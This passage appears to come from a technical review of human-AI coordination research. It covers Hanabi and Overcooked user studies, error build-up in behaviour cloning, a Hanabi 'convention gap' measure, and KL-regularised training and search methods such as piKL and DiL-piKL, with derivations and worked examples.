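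A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner encounters a wider range of situations. The benefit of training with a clone might come from this variety and have little to do with human habits. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because population-based training had not closed the gap.

This explanation looks stronger now that Gessler and colleagues have narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by varying the starting points. They conclude that the original Overcooked is not an especially hard test of coordination. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pairing people with agents trained alongside the clone and with agents trained alongside an equally erratic partner that is not human-like.

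### Hanabi: similar scores, different opinions

Hanabi depends more on conventions than Overcooked does. Before 2021, few researchers had tested Hanabi agents with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) surveys published results, including those for a self-play agent that averaged 24.0 points with itself, 21.1 with agents from other training runs and only 9.2 with people. Other-Play, the method designed for coordination with unfamiliar partners, averaged 24.1, 22.5 and 15.8 in the same three pairings. The averages with people are rough because each person played only one game with each agent and the experiment used only two deck shuffles.

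Siu and colleagues ran a more careful comparison between an Other-Play agent and SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. SmartBot scored 23.0 in self-play, the highest of any rule-based agent. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to like it more because, unlike SmartBot, it was designed for unfamiliar partners.

Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent. They did not know which agent was which, and the order varied. They answered questions about their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end. Most were experienced players, with 19 rating their experience at 6 or 7 out of 7.

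The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). This gives no sign that Other-Play was worse, but there were too few players, and their scores varied too much, to conclude that the agents were equally good. Participants scored significantly higher in their second set of games than in their first, probably because they were learning.

The players' opinions were much less balanced. In the final comparison, they preferred SmartBot to Other-Play on all seven questions about the agents' merits, including which they trusted more, which they understood more and which was the better Hanabi player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference. Comments suggested that players sometimes found Other-Play undemanding to work with because they had given up on it. One complained of it, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

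Four players show how far score and preference can diverge. Three of them had reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and the fourth, Participant 2, had the highest total over all six games. Every one of them scored far more with Other-Play and still preferred SmartBot:

| Player | Total over three games with Other-Play (out of 75) | Total over three games with SmartBot (out of 75) |
|---|---|---|
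| Participant 2 | 68 | 54 |
| Participant 6 | 57 | 28 |
| Participant 19 | 68 | 48 |
| Participant 20 | 70 | 35 |

Novices rated the agents about equally after each game, while experienced players rated Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, but this overstates how the novices felt.

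Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes that knowledge less useful. Other-Play also assumes that its partner has been trained in a similar way, and some Other-Play agents still develop private signals, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". Human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. Participants could not do this with either agent, but SmartBot's rules already included common human conventions.

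### A larger Hanabi study

The 2021 experiment tested only one learned agent, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed it with a study of eight agents and 241 participants. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers left out the first game with each agent as practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score.

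Some of the highest ratings for teamwork went to learned agents trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private signals. People can therefore prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. This time, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. The researchers describe this as broadly in line with their 2021 result, but players in that study clearly favoured SmartBot. A less expert group of players might explain the change, since the novices in 2021 also rated the two alike.

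The larger study confirmed that score is a poor guide to preference. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's teamwork rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Success with other agents was no better a guide. Of the eight agents, Other-Play had the highest average score when paired with agents trained or programmed in other ways (16.4 points, against SmartBot's 10.4), but people did not rate it any higher.

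Visible blunders may be part of the reason, though the evidence is mixed. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43 per cent followed a play that the agent should have known would fail. Agents that more often threw away a card they knew they could play also received lower ratings. But when the random agent was excluded, an agent's rating was not significantly predicted by how often it played a card it should have known would fail.

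Neither study by Siu and colleagues had people play with another person for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from an experiment that included this comparison. In that experiment, 94 participants played two rounds of Hanabi with a person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based agent.

The 2025 comparison by Siu and colleagues also had no imitators. It left out a clone of human players, and an agent trained to maximise reward while staying close to human play, because the agents' developers had not released the models. The Hanabi studies therefore compare hand-written conventions with several kinds of reward maximisation, and do not show how people would rate a partner that had learned its conventions from human games.

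## Which human conventions does imitation capture, and what does it miss?

An agent trained to imitate human players learns the conventions they use most often, but it can miss rare ones that people use with great success. It also often plays worse than the people it learned from, because its own errors take it into situations its data do not cover, it blends players of different habits and skill, and it does not plan ahead. In Hanabi, researchers can measure how far players go beyond the literal content of hints, and so check which conventions the agent keeps.

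### Errors that build up

A clone's own actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can lead it into a situation that never came up in the data, where another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic statement of this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A clone that errs with probability ε per step in the situations its expert reaches can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the Tε one might expect.

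Suppose a clone makes an average of one error per 1,000 steps, and a task takes 100 steps. If errors had no lasting effect, the clone would average 0.1 errors per run. If the first error made every later action wrong too, it would average about 5.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The researchers let the clone play, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the data and train again. If the expert can recover quickly from the clone's mistakes, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T. But DAgger needs an expert who is available during training, so it can't be used with only a collection of old games.

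Later theoretical results are more favourable to cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic penalty that researchers normally use, whereas the older analysis counted wrong actions. They assumed the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the clone's loss of reward grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But for experts who act partly at random, growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable. A group of people resembles the second kind of expert, because different players do different things in the same situation.

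The problem can be worse when actions are continuous, as in steering. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors there can grow exponentially, and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) gives an example from a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. A clone trained on 80,000 time steps of human play learned to follow the ball, but collisions kept pushing its peg against the walls. The human players did not go there, so the clone had not learned how to get back. In a separate test with artificial data, a clone trained on 60 times as much data hit the ball more often but still did worse than the expert. The network was small, so a larger one might have made better use of the extra data.

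Drift does severe damage in Hanabi because a third mistake reduces the score to 0. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on 101,096 two-player games, but the clones still scored 0 in 11 to 18 per cent of games with copies of themselves. Their three-player clones, trained on 46,525 games, scored 0 in 66 to 76 per cent.

A clone trained only on the 1,858 two-player games the researchers released did far worse, averaging 2.12 points with human proxies, although the games it had learned from averaged 23.37. Compared with six other methods that used only the released games or no human data, it was the best at predicting human moves but the worst partner. Predicting moves is an easier test than playing because each prediction starts from a position that people actually reached, even if the clone's earlier predictions were wrong.

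### One model of many players

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes drift from another failure, in which a model averages distinct strategies. If half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average steering angle will hit the obstacle. A model that predicts the probability of each option avoids this by picking one side.

The difficulty returns when a convention covers several decisions. Suppose half the players always follow one convention and half always follow another. A clone with no memory, choosing afresh at each of five decisions, will follow a single convention throughout in only one game out of 16. A clone that uses the game's history, like those of Dizdarević and colleagues, can work out from the early moves which convention applies.

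Players also differ in skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a clone trained on mostly intermediate players is often intermediate too, and may play noticeably worse than the average person in the data. The paper's Hanabi clone averaged 19.72 points in self-play. An agent trained with such a clone has little chance to learn how to work with strong players.

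Averaging can also improve play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess models that other researchers trained to imitate players at different levels. The weakest Maia models appear to outperform the people they imitate when the models always play their most probable move. People make different mistakes, so a mistake is seldom the most common move.

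The imitator in the game with choices A, B and C would gain in the same way. If it always picked C, its most probable choice, it would be playing the best response to people. Picking the most probable choice does not help with mistakes that most people share.

### Weaker than the people they copy

The advantage disappears with stronger players. The strongest Maia model learned from roughly 10 million games between people rated 1900 to 1999 on the chess site Lichess, but Jacob and colleagues report that it falls hundreds of rating points short of those players. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. In Go, models trained to imitate top players have not risen above the middle expert ranks on online servers.

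The evidence from Diplomacy is less direct because no people took part in the test. Jacob and colleagues filled each game's seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. Their program trained to imitate human players scored 7.9 per cent on average, while SearchBot, which earlier research had found to play at about human level, scored 13.4 per cent.

One likely reason for the weakness is that a clone does not plan. A strong player may spend minutes working out what will follow from a move, but the record contains only the move, and the clone has to reach it in a single pass through its network. Jacob and colleagues tested this explanation by letting clones look ahead through 50 simulated lines of play, guided by their own predictions. If the explanation is right, looking ahead should help the clones predict human moves better.

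| Model | Human moves predicted by the clone alone | With look-ahead, at the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, players rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, but the margin of error is only about 0.1 points, and in chess the gains grow with the strength of the players. The explanation also fits the result in bullet chess, where people have almost no time to think. This is the only kind of chess in which the strongest Maia model plays roughly as well as the people it imitates.

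The Diplomacy results support only half of this account. Adding look-ahead to the clone raised its average score in the pool from 7.9 per cent to over 30 per cent, but did not clearly improve its predictions of human moves.

### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure than scores and prediction rates, which do not show the conventions a player uses. For every card played in Hanabi, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

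In one of their examples, hints have established that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card will fit if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. In the partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. No hint has said anything about the player's other cards. The player can then count the copies that remain out of sight:

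| Possible card | Copies out of sight | Result if played |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | succeeds |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | fails |
| Blue 2 | 1 | fails |
| Blue 3 | 0 | – |
| Blue 4 | 2 | succeeds |
| Blue 5 | 1 | fails |

Five of the eight copies would fail, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. On literal content alone, playing the card is a bad bet, but it becomes a good one if the partner has just pointed the card out and both players treat such a hint as "play this now". If people made 100 plays with this same risk and only 10 failed, the gap between the literal and actual failure rates would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

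Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what happened in the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. In 2.06 million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

A positive gap therefore indicates that the partner's choices carried extra information, provided the other two conditions hold. It does not prove that the players share a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. A gap of zero also proves little, because a player who only plays cards that are certain to be playable has a gap of zero whatever the partner does.

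### People compared with trained agents

The human data are 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on the site hanab.live. Based on literal information alone, 31.4 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.3 per cent did. Choosing the safest card does not fully explain this low rate, because the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time on the same turns.

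The same measure works for agents trained at different levels of off-belief learning. Level 1 agents interpret hints almost literally, and agents at each higher level can infer more from them.

| Players | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
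| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

A larger gap does not mean better play. Fukushima and Puphal report in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that level 5 averages 24.16 points per game, while the human games average 18.52. The human average is low partly because it includes games that scored 0. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 human games that exclude those scoring 0. In these, people score almost as well as level 5, and their gap is still larger, at 27.6 points.

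The gap also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which people played with three hand-written programs. Full and Intentional choose hints by predicting what the person will do in response, while Outer does not. People took similar literal risks with all three, but 14.4 per cent of their plays failed with Full and 34.4 per cent with Outer. The gap was 24.1 points with Full and 6.2 with Outer, and this difference held among people who had played with both.

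People and level 5 agree on the most common convention, which is to play a card as soon as the partner gives a colour hint that points to it. The gap here is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5.

People and level 5 differ most in plays that follow a hint about a different card, which Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference. When the play comes just after a colour hint of this kind, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. The clearest case is the two-player form of the finesse, in which a hint about one card signals that the partner should play a never-hinted card from an agreed position in the hand. In the human games, the 193 plays that fit this pattern had a literal failure probability of 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of them failed.

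Indirect reference is rare, making up about 4 per cent of human plays and 0.5 per cent of level 5's. Multiplying each gap by its share of plays suggests that indirect reference accounts for roughly half of the 4.5-point difference between people and level 5. The rest comes from more common situations, such as playing a card some turns after the hint about it.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce the finesse. Each level interprets a hint as though the level below had given it, and at the lowest level a hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content. Adding more levels would not necessarily help.

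### What survives cloning

Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 of the released human games. As a control, they trained a second clone the same way on a similar number of level 5's games. They preregistered their predictions, including that the human clone would keep the common colour-hint convention and lose indirect reference.

When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored 0 in every game, and the control clone scored 0 in 97 per cent of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with level 5 for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays.

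| Situation | Gap for people, in points | Gap for the human clone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 |
| Just after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Just after a rank hint about another card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the common convention but lost the others. Like people, it still played cards that no hint had touched, but it did so at the wrong moments. When it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time. The control clone, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of level 5's pattern, so the small dataset does not explain the whole loss.

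The choice of partner makes these results harder to interpret. Level 5 hardly ever uses indirect reference, so even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would fail when it read one into level 5's hints. The control does not resolve this problem, because it played with the agent it had copied. People had the same trouble in the older experiment with hand-written programs, where their plays of cards that no hint had touched failed 84.3 per cent of the time, more than the 72.2 per cent expected from literal information. A fairer test would pair the clone with players from the community whose games it learned from.

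Rarity is still a plausible cause, because a situation that makes up 1 per cent of the data has little influence on the cloning penalty. The released games contain 229 plays of a never-hinted card just after a hint about another card, about one every eight games. The clone would have to learn from these few examples which hints call for such a play and which card to choose.

More data should help. As Fukushima and Puphal increased the control's training set from 1,858 games to 20,000, the correlation between its pattern of gaps and level 5's rose from 0.84 to 0.97. If the rare plays occur at the same rate in the full collection of 101,096 two-player games, it would contain about 13,000 of them. The human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built from that collection may therefore have learned the finesse, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

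Losing a convention may not lower the score much if players can convey the same message another way. When the researchers stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, its score fell by only 2 points, because it made many of the same plays a turn later. They could not run this test on the finesse because no agent uses it often enough. Misusing a convention does more harm, because the team loses a life with every failed play.

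The human figures come from the hanab.live community, which is unusual in publishing and teaching a system of conventions that includes the finesse. The gap is already 23.6 points for pairs who appear together in only one game, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more, so most players seem to know the system already when they pair up. The released games have almost the same pattern, but they come from the same community and so aren't evidence of how other people play. Casual players may rarely use the finesse, in which case a clone of their games would have little such behaviour to lose.

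## How can an agent pursue reward and stay close to human play?

Researchers can train an agent to maximise the task's reward minus a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from people. The agent then follows human habits where several choices are about equally good, and departs from them where following them would greatly reduce reward. If the penalty is too weak, the agent may settle on a convention that people do not use. Starting the agent from human play without the penalty does not reliably keep it close to how people play.

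### The objective and its solution

Take a single decision. Q(a) is the expected return from action a, given how the partner plays. The *anchor policy* τ is a fixed policy, usually cloned from people, and τ(a) is the probability it gives to a. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises:

F(π) = Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected reward. The *KL divergence* in the second term measures how far π departs from τ:

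KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a))

The divergence is zero when the policies π and τ are equal, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that are rare under τ. In the earlier game with choices A, B and C, people pick C 80 per cent of the time and A and B 10 per cent each. The divergence from human play is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 for always picking C and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for always picking A. The *regularisation strength* λ sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of divergence. With λ = 0.2, the penalty for always picking A is 0.46 points.

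At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another cannot improve F. The rate at which F changes with π(a) must therefore be the same number, μ, for every action:

Q(a) − λ·[log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1] = μ

Rearranging gives log(π(a)/τ(a)) = Q(a)/λ − (μ/λ + 1). The bracket is the same for every action, so after taking exponentials it becomes a constant factor. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes that factor:

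π(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b)·exp(Q(b)/λ)

F curves downwards everywhere, so this is its only maximum. In short, π(a) is proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Comparing two actions shows what λ does:

π(a)/π(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ)

The agent starts from the odds that a human would choose one action over another and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. A lead of λ points multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Since people choose C eight times as often as A, A's reward must exceed C's by λ·log 8, or about 2.1λ, before the agent picks the two equally often.

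When λ is very large, Q(a)/λ is close to zero for every action, so π nearly equals τ and the agent imitates human play, including its errors. When λ is close to zero, the action with the highest Q gets nearly all the probability, as in ordinary reward maximisation. If several actions tie for the highest Q, the agent still divides its choices among them in proportion to their probabilities under τ. For any λ above zero, the agent never takes an action that has zero probability under τ.

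λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, and researchers have used values of λ from 0.0001 to about 0.3. In Hanabi, where scores go up to 25, they have used values from 1 to 10. In games with many steps, Q(a) is the expected return over the rest of the game. In the Diplomacy and Hanabi methods described below, Q includes only the game score, not the penalties the agent will incur later.

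### The A, B and C example in self-play

With a fixed partner, Q does not change, and applying the formula once gives the answer. In self-play the partner is a copy, so Q depends on the agent's own policy. A match on A or B pays 1.0 and a match on C pays 0.9, which gives:

Q(A) = π(A), Q(B) = π(B), Q(C) = 0.9·π(C)

The calculation applies the formula, gives the copy the new policy, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose the agent starts by always picking A, and λ = 0.15. The three weights in the first round are:

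- A: 0.1 × exp(1/0.15) = 78.6
- B: 0.1 × exp(0) = 0.1
- C: 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8

A's share is 78.6/79.5 = 98.9 per cent. The copy now picks A slightly less often, so Q(A) falls to 0.989, and A's share in the second round is 98.7 per cent. It stays there in further rounds, so the wrong convention persists.

With λ = 0.2, A's weight in the first round is only 0.1 × exp(5) = 14.8. A's share is therefore 14.8/15.7 = 94.3 per cent, and C's is 5.1 per cent. In the second round, Q(A) = 0.943 and Q(C) = 0.9 × 0.051 = 0.046. The weights are then 11.15 for A, 0.10 for B and 1.01 for C, so A's share falls to 91.0 per cent and C's rises to 8.2 per cent. Each round lowers the reward for A and raises it for C. A falls to 76.9 per cent after six rounds and 11.4 per cent after nine, and play settles with C at 99.7 per cent.

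The table gives the final result for several values of λ, always starting from an agent that picks A.

| λ | Most common choice at the end | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | A, 98.7% | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | C, 99.7% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1 | C, 89.5% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Very large | C, 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The switch from A to C happens at λ ≈ 0.188. Raising λ further only brings back the human inconsistency that lowers the imitator's score.

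C scores higher than A under the penalised objective at values of λ much too small for training to move a pair from A to C. If both copies always pick A, each gets 1 − 2.30λ after the penalty, and if both always pick C, each gets 0.9 − 0.22λ, so C is ahead once λ exceeds about 0.05. But a copy that switches to C alone earns nothing from a partner who still picks A, so at λ = 0.15 a pair that starts by picking A keeps doing so. A run that starts from the human frequencies at the same λ ends up picking C 99.9 per cent of the time.

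### From recorded actions to regularised search

Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two objectives without a separate clone. In their method, *observationally augmented self-play*, each training update raises both the expected reward and the log probability of the actions in a small set of recorded play, with the second term weighted by λ.

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why training with recorded play should help in terms of a convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which training leads to that convention. In a simplified version of the method, two players start with random policies and take turns switching to a best response. The data change only the starting policies, where each recorded action replaces the random one. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the data never shrink the basin of the convention they came from, and that the right data enlarge it. The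 proof assumes that when a partner moves closer to a convention, the best response to that partner moves closer too.

Holding players to the data throughout training can create conventions that do not exist in the real game. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they all end up making the same choice. If the data force one agent to pick A, the other four can still settle on B, and the group stays split. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest reducing λ to zero during training, although a constant λ of 1 did not cause this problem in their tests.

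In the A, B and C game, the penalty can fade out once λ = 0.2 has moved play to C. Lowering λ to zero then leaves both copies always picking C, which is also the best response to people. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) likewise used a temporary imitation term in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The resulting policies stayed close to recorded human play but earned more, and the most a player could gain by switching strategy was about a thousand times smaller.

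Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty during planning, when the agent is choosing a move. Earlier work had mostly used KL penalties to help agents explore or learn from less data, and their aim was to model people. Their algorithm for Diplomacy, *piKL-hedge*, goes through these steps on each turn:

1. The cloned policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The players choose among these actions in many simulated rounds, and a value network trained on human games estimates how good each outcome is.
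3. After each round, the algorithm updates Q(a), the average reward that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far.
4. Each player's next policy is proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ·log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)].
5. The agent plays its average policy over all the rounds.

The number κ keeps the early rounds varied and shrinks towards zero. When κ is zero, the expression in step 4 becomes τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution derived above.

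Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the algorithm's divergence from the anchor is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games the result is close to an equilibrium, where the most a player could gain by switching strategies is λ times the logarithm of 1/τ(a) for the anchor's rarest action. If that action has a probability of 0.001 and λ is 0.001, the player could gain at most about 0.007.

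In Diplomacy, a moderate penalty lowered neither the agent's score nor its accuracy in predicting human orders. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone would against six copies of itself. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5 per cent higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent better.

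### Players of different strength

Real opponents include both careful and less careful players, but a model with a single λ treats them all as equally careful. If people choose two actions equally often in the records but one is worth 0.1 less, a less careful player with λ = 0.1 picks the worse action 0.37 times as often as the better one, while a careful player with λ = 0.01 picks it only about 0.00005 times as often.

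In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value of λ with a probability distribution. In *DiL-piKL* (distributional lambda piKL), each player draws a new λ in every simulated round. A player with a high λ plays much like the clone, while one with a low λ looks harder for the best move. On most turns, the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 were equally likely.

The agent itself plays with λ = 0.0001. The simulation does not reveal this value to the other players, so they respond to the agent as they would to any player drawn from the distribution. On the first turn, the agent uses higher values and plays with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

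Separating the λ assumed for the population from the λ the agent plays with lets one algorithm cover three kinds of behaviour:

| λ assumed for the population | λ the agent plays with | Result | In the A, B and C game |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Imitation | Picks C 80% of the time |
| High | Low | Best response to imitators | Always picks C |
| Low | Low | Equilibrium play | May always pick A |

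Changing a single shared λ moves the agent only between imitation and equilibrium play. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the agent to play close to a best response to a better model of people than the clone. They argue that people are less likely than the clone to make very bad moves, and that a range of simulated players gives the agent less chance to exploit one model's quirks.

### Why a human starting point is not enough

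A simpler method is to start self-play from a clone and leave out the penalty. This works in the A, B and C game because C is the best response to a human-like partner, so training moves towards C and stays there.

In longer games, training can move an agent away from human play in many more ways. The first update trains the agent with a human-like partner, but each later update trains it with a copy of itself that training has already changed. If a small departure from human play earns more reward with the current copy, the next copy adapts to it, and nothing in the reward moves the pair back towards human play.

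In their 2021 Diplomacy work, Bakhtin and colleagues started one agent from networks trained on human games. Against six SearchBots, it scored 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after 300,000. The drop is within the margin of error, and both scores are well above the 11.0 per cent that DORA scored after starting from scratch. Starting from human play therefore had some lasting benefit.

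A second version took its candidate moves from the fixed human policy throughout its training games. Its score declined more clearly, from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. Restricting the agent to plausible human moves slowed the drift but did not stop it, probably because the agent still ignored how common each move was when choosing. The best results came from stopping training early. When the 2022 team retrained the first kind of agent, its predictions of human moves also got worse as training went on, while an agent trained with DiL-piKL stayed accurate.

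To isolate the effect of the penalty in two-player Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight agents from the same clone for 20 billion steps each, changing only λ. Their training objective weights reward by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so their λ values are not comparable with those above.

| λ | Perfect scores in 5,000 self-play games | Scores of 0 in 5,000 self-play games | Human moves predicted |
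|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The clone predicted 67.4 per cent of moves and averaged 19.53 points in self-play. The agent trained without a penalty scored much higher than the clone in self-play, but did badly when paired with it. During training, the agent had lost about half of what it had learned about human moves and developed a different way to play. With λ = 0.01, the penalty was too weak to prevent this. The self-play average was highest, at 23.42, when λ = 0.13.

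Training without a penalty can also make an agent play worse. In a three-player test, the clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two human proxies. After further training without the penalty (λ = 0), the same network averaged 3.99 with its copies and 6.93 with the proxies. Its scores fell sharply early in training and then recovered slowly. Dizdarević and colleagues did not see this slow recovery with other training settings, so part of the drop may come from poor tuning.

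The anchor also has to stay fixed. If researchers replaced it with the agent's latest policy after every round and Q stayed the same, the second round would produce a policy proportional to τ(a)·exp(2Q(a)/λ), and the tenth would produce one proportional to τ(a)·exp(10Q(a)/λ). Ten rounds would have the same effect as dividing λ by ten. In their 2022 Hanabi work, Hu and colleagues trained a series of improved human models and kept the original clone as the anchor for all of them to prevent this kind of drift.

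### The penalty in search and in training

A penalty applied during search affects the agent's next move. Researchers can change λ without retraining, and the agent can work out a move in a situation its network handles badly. But search takes time on every move and needs a simulator and a model of the other players. It also relies on estimates of each position's value. If those estimates come from self-play without a penalty, they are based on continuations that people would not play.

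A penalty in training teaches the network human habits, and the network can then act quickly. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) applied a penalty in both training and search. They ran their search algorithm, DiL-piKL, on every turn of the self-play games and trained the networks on its results. The value network learned to estimate what a position is worth when strong, human-like play follows. This matters in positions that a careful player can defend but an imitation-trained network would lose through a blunder.

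Hu and colleagues used the penalty at three stages, each time for a different purpose. First, they generated games by running regularised search with several values of λ, and trained a human model on those games. The model takes λ as an input, so it can stand in for players of different skill. It averaged 21.8 points in self-play at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.

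They then trained a best response to the human model. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ·log τ(a). If people almost never take an action, log τ(a) is a large negative number, so the agent picks that action only if its Q(a) is much higher than that of the alternatives. A slight advantage isn't enough, because it may only reflect a quirk of the human model.

Finally, during play, they ran search with the best-response agent as the anchor and a high λ. The search changes the agent's move only when that move looks disastrous, which can happen when a person creates a situation the agent never saw in training.

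The penalty applies to the Hanabi proxies and the driving agents only during training. It compares the agent with the clone in every situation the agent reaches, whereas observationally augmented self-play applies its imitation term only in the recorded situations. This gives the agent human guidance outside the recorded games, but the clone is least reliable there. The reward has to correct the clone's errors, which is a reason to keep λ modest.

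Cornelisse and colleagues trained their 2026 driving policies from scratch and relied on the penalty alone to bring in human habits, so starting from a cloned policy is not necessary either. The anchor has to take little compute to run, because training uses it at every step. Cornelisse's team points out that another team, which used a large traffic model as its anchor, trained for only 1 billion steps, compared with their own 20 billion, largely because the model needed a lot of compute.

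### The two directions of the KL term

KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective above uses KL(π‖τ), as does the Diplomacy work. Dizdarević and colleagues used KL(τ‖π) for their Hanabi proxies, as did Cornelisse and Vinitsky in 2024 and Cornelisse and colleagues in 2026 for driving:

KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a)·log(τ(a)/π(a))

This version weights each action by how often people take it, so it becomes very large if the agent gives up something people do. Repeating the derivation with this penalty gives a different solution:

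π(a) = λ·τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

The number α makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is larger than every Q(a), though an action people never take can be an exception if it has the highest Q. In the A, B and C game with a human partner and λ = 0.2, an agent using KL(π‖τ) picks C 98.9 per cent of the time and A and B 0.6 per cent each. With KL(τ‖π), it picks C 94.9 per cent of the time and A and B 2.5 per cent each, so it makes the uncommon human choices more often.

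The two penalties also differ for actions that people never take. Suppose an agent gives half its probability to such an action and divides the other half as people do. KL(π‖τ) is then infinite, while KL(τ‖π) is log 2, or about 0.69. KL(π‖τ) is therefore better at keeping an agent away from moves that would baffle a partner. KL(τ‖π) suits a human proxy because it better preserves the full range of human behaviour.

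In practice, minimising KL(τ‖π) amounts to behavioural cloning in the situations the agent visits, with the anchor's probabilities as the targets. It resembles DAgger with a clone in place of the human expert.

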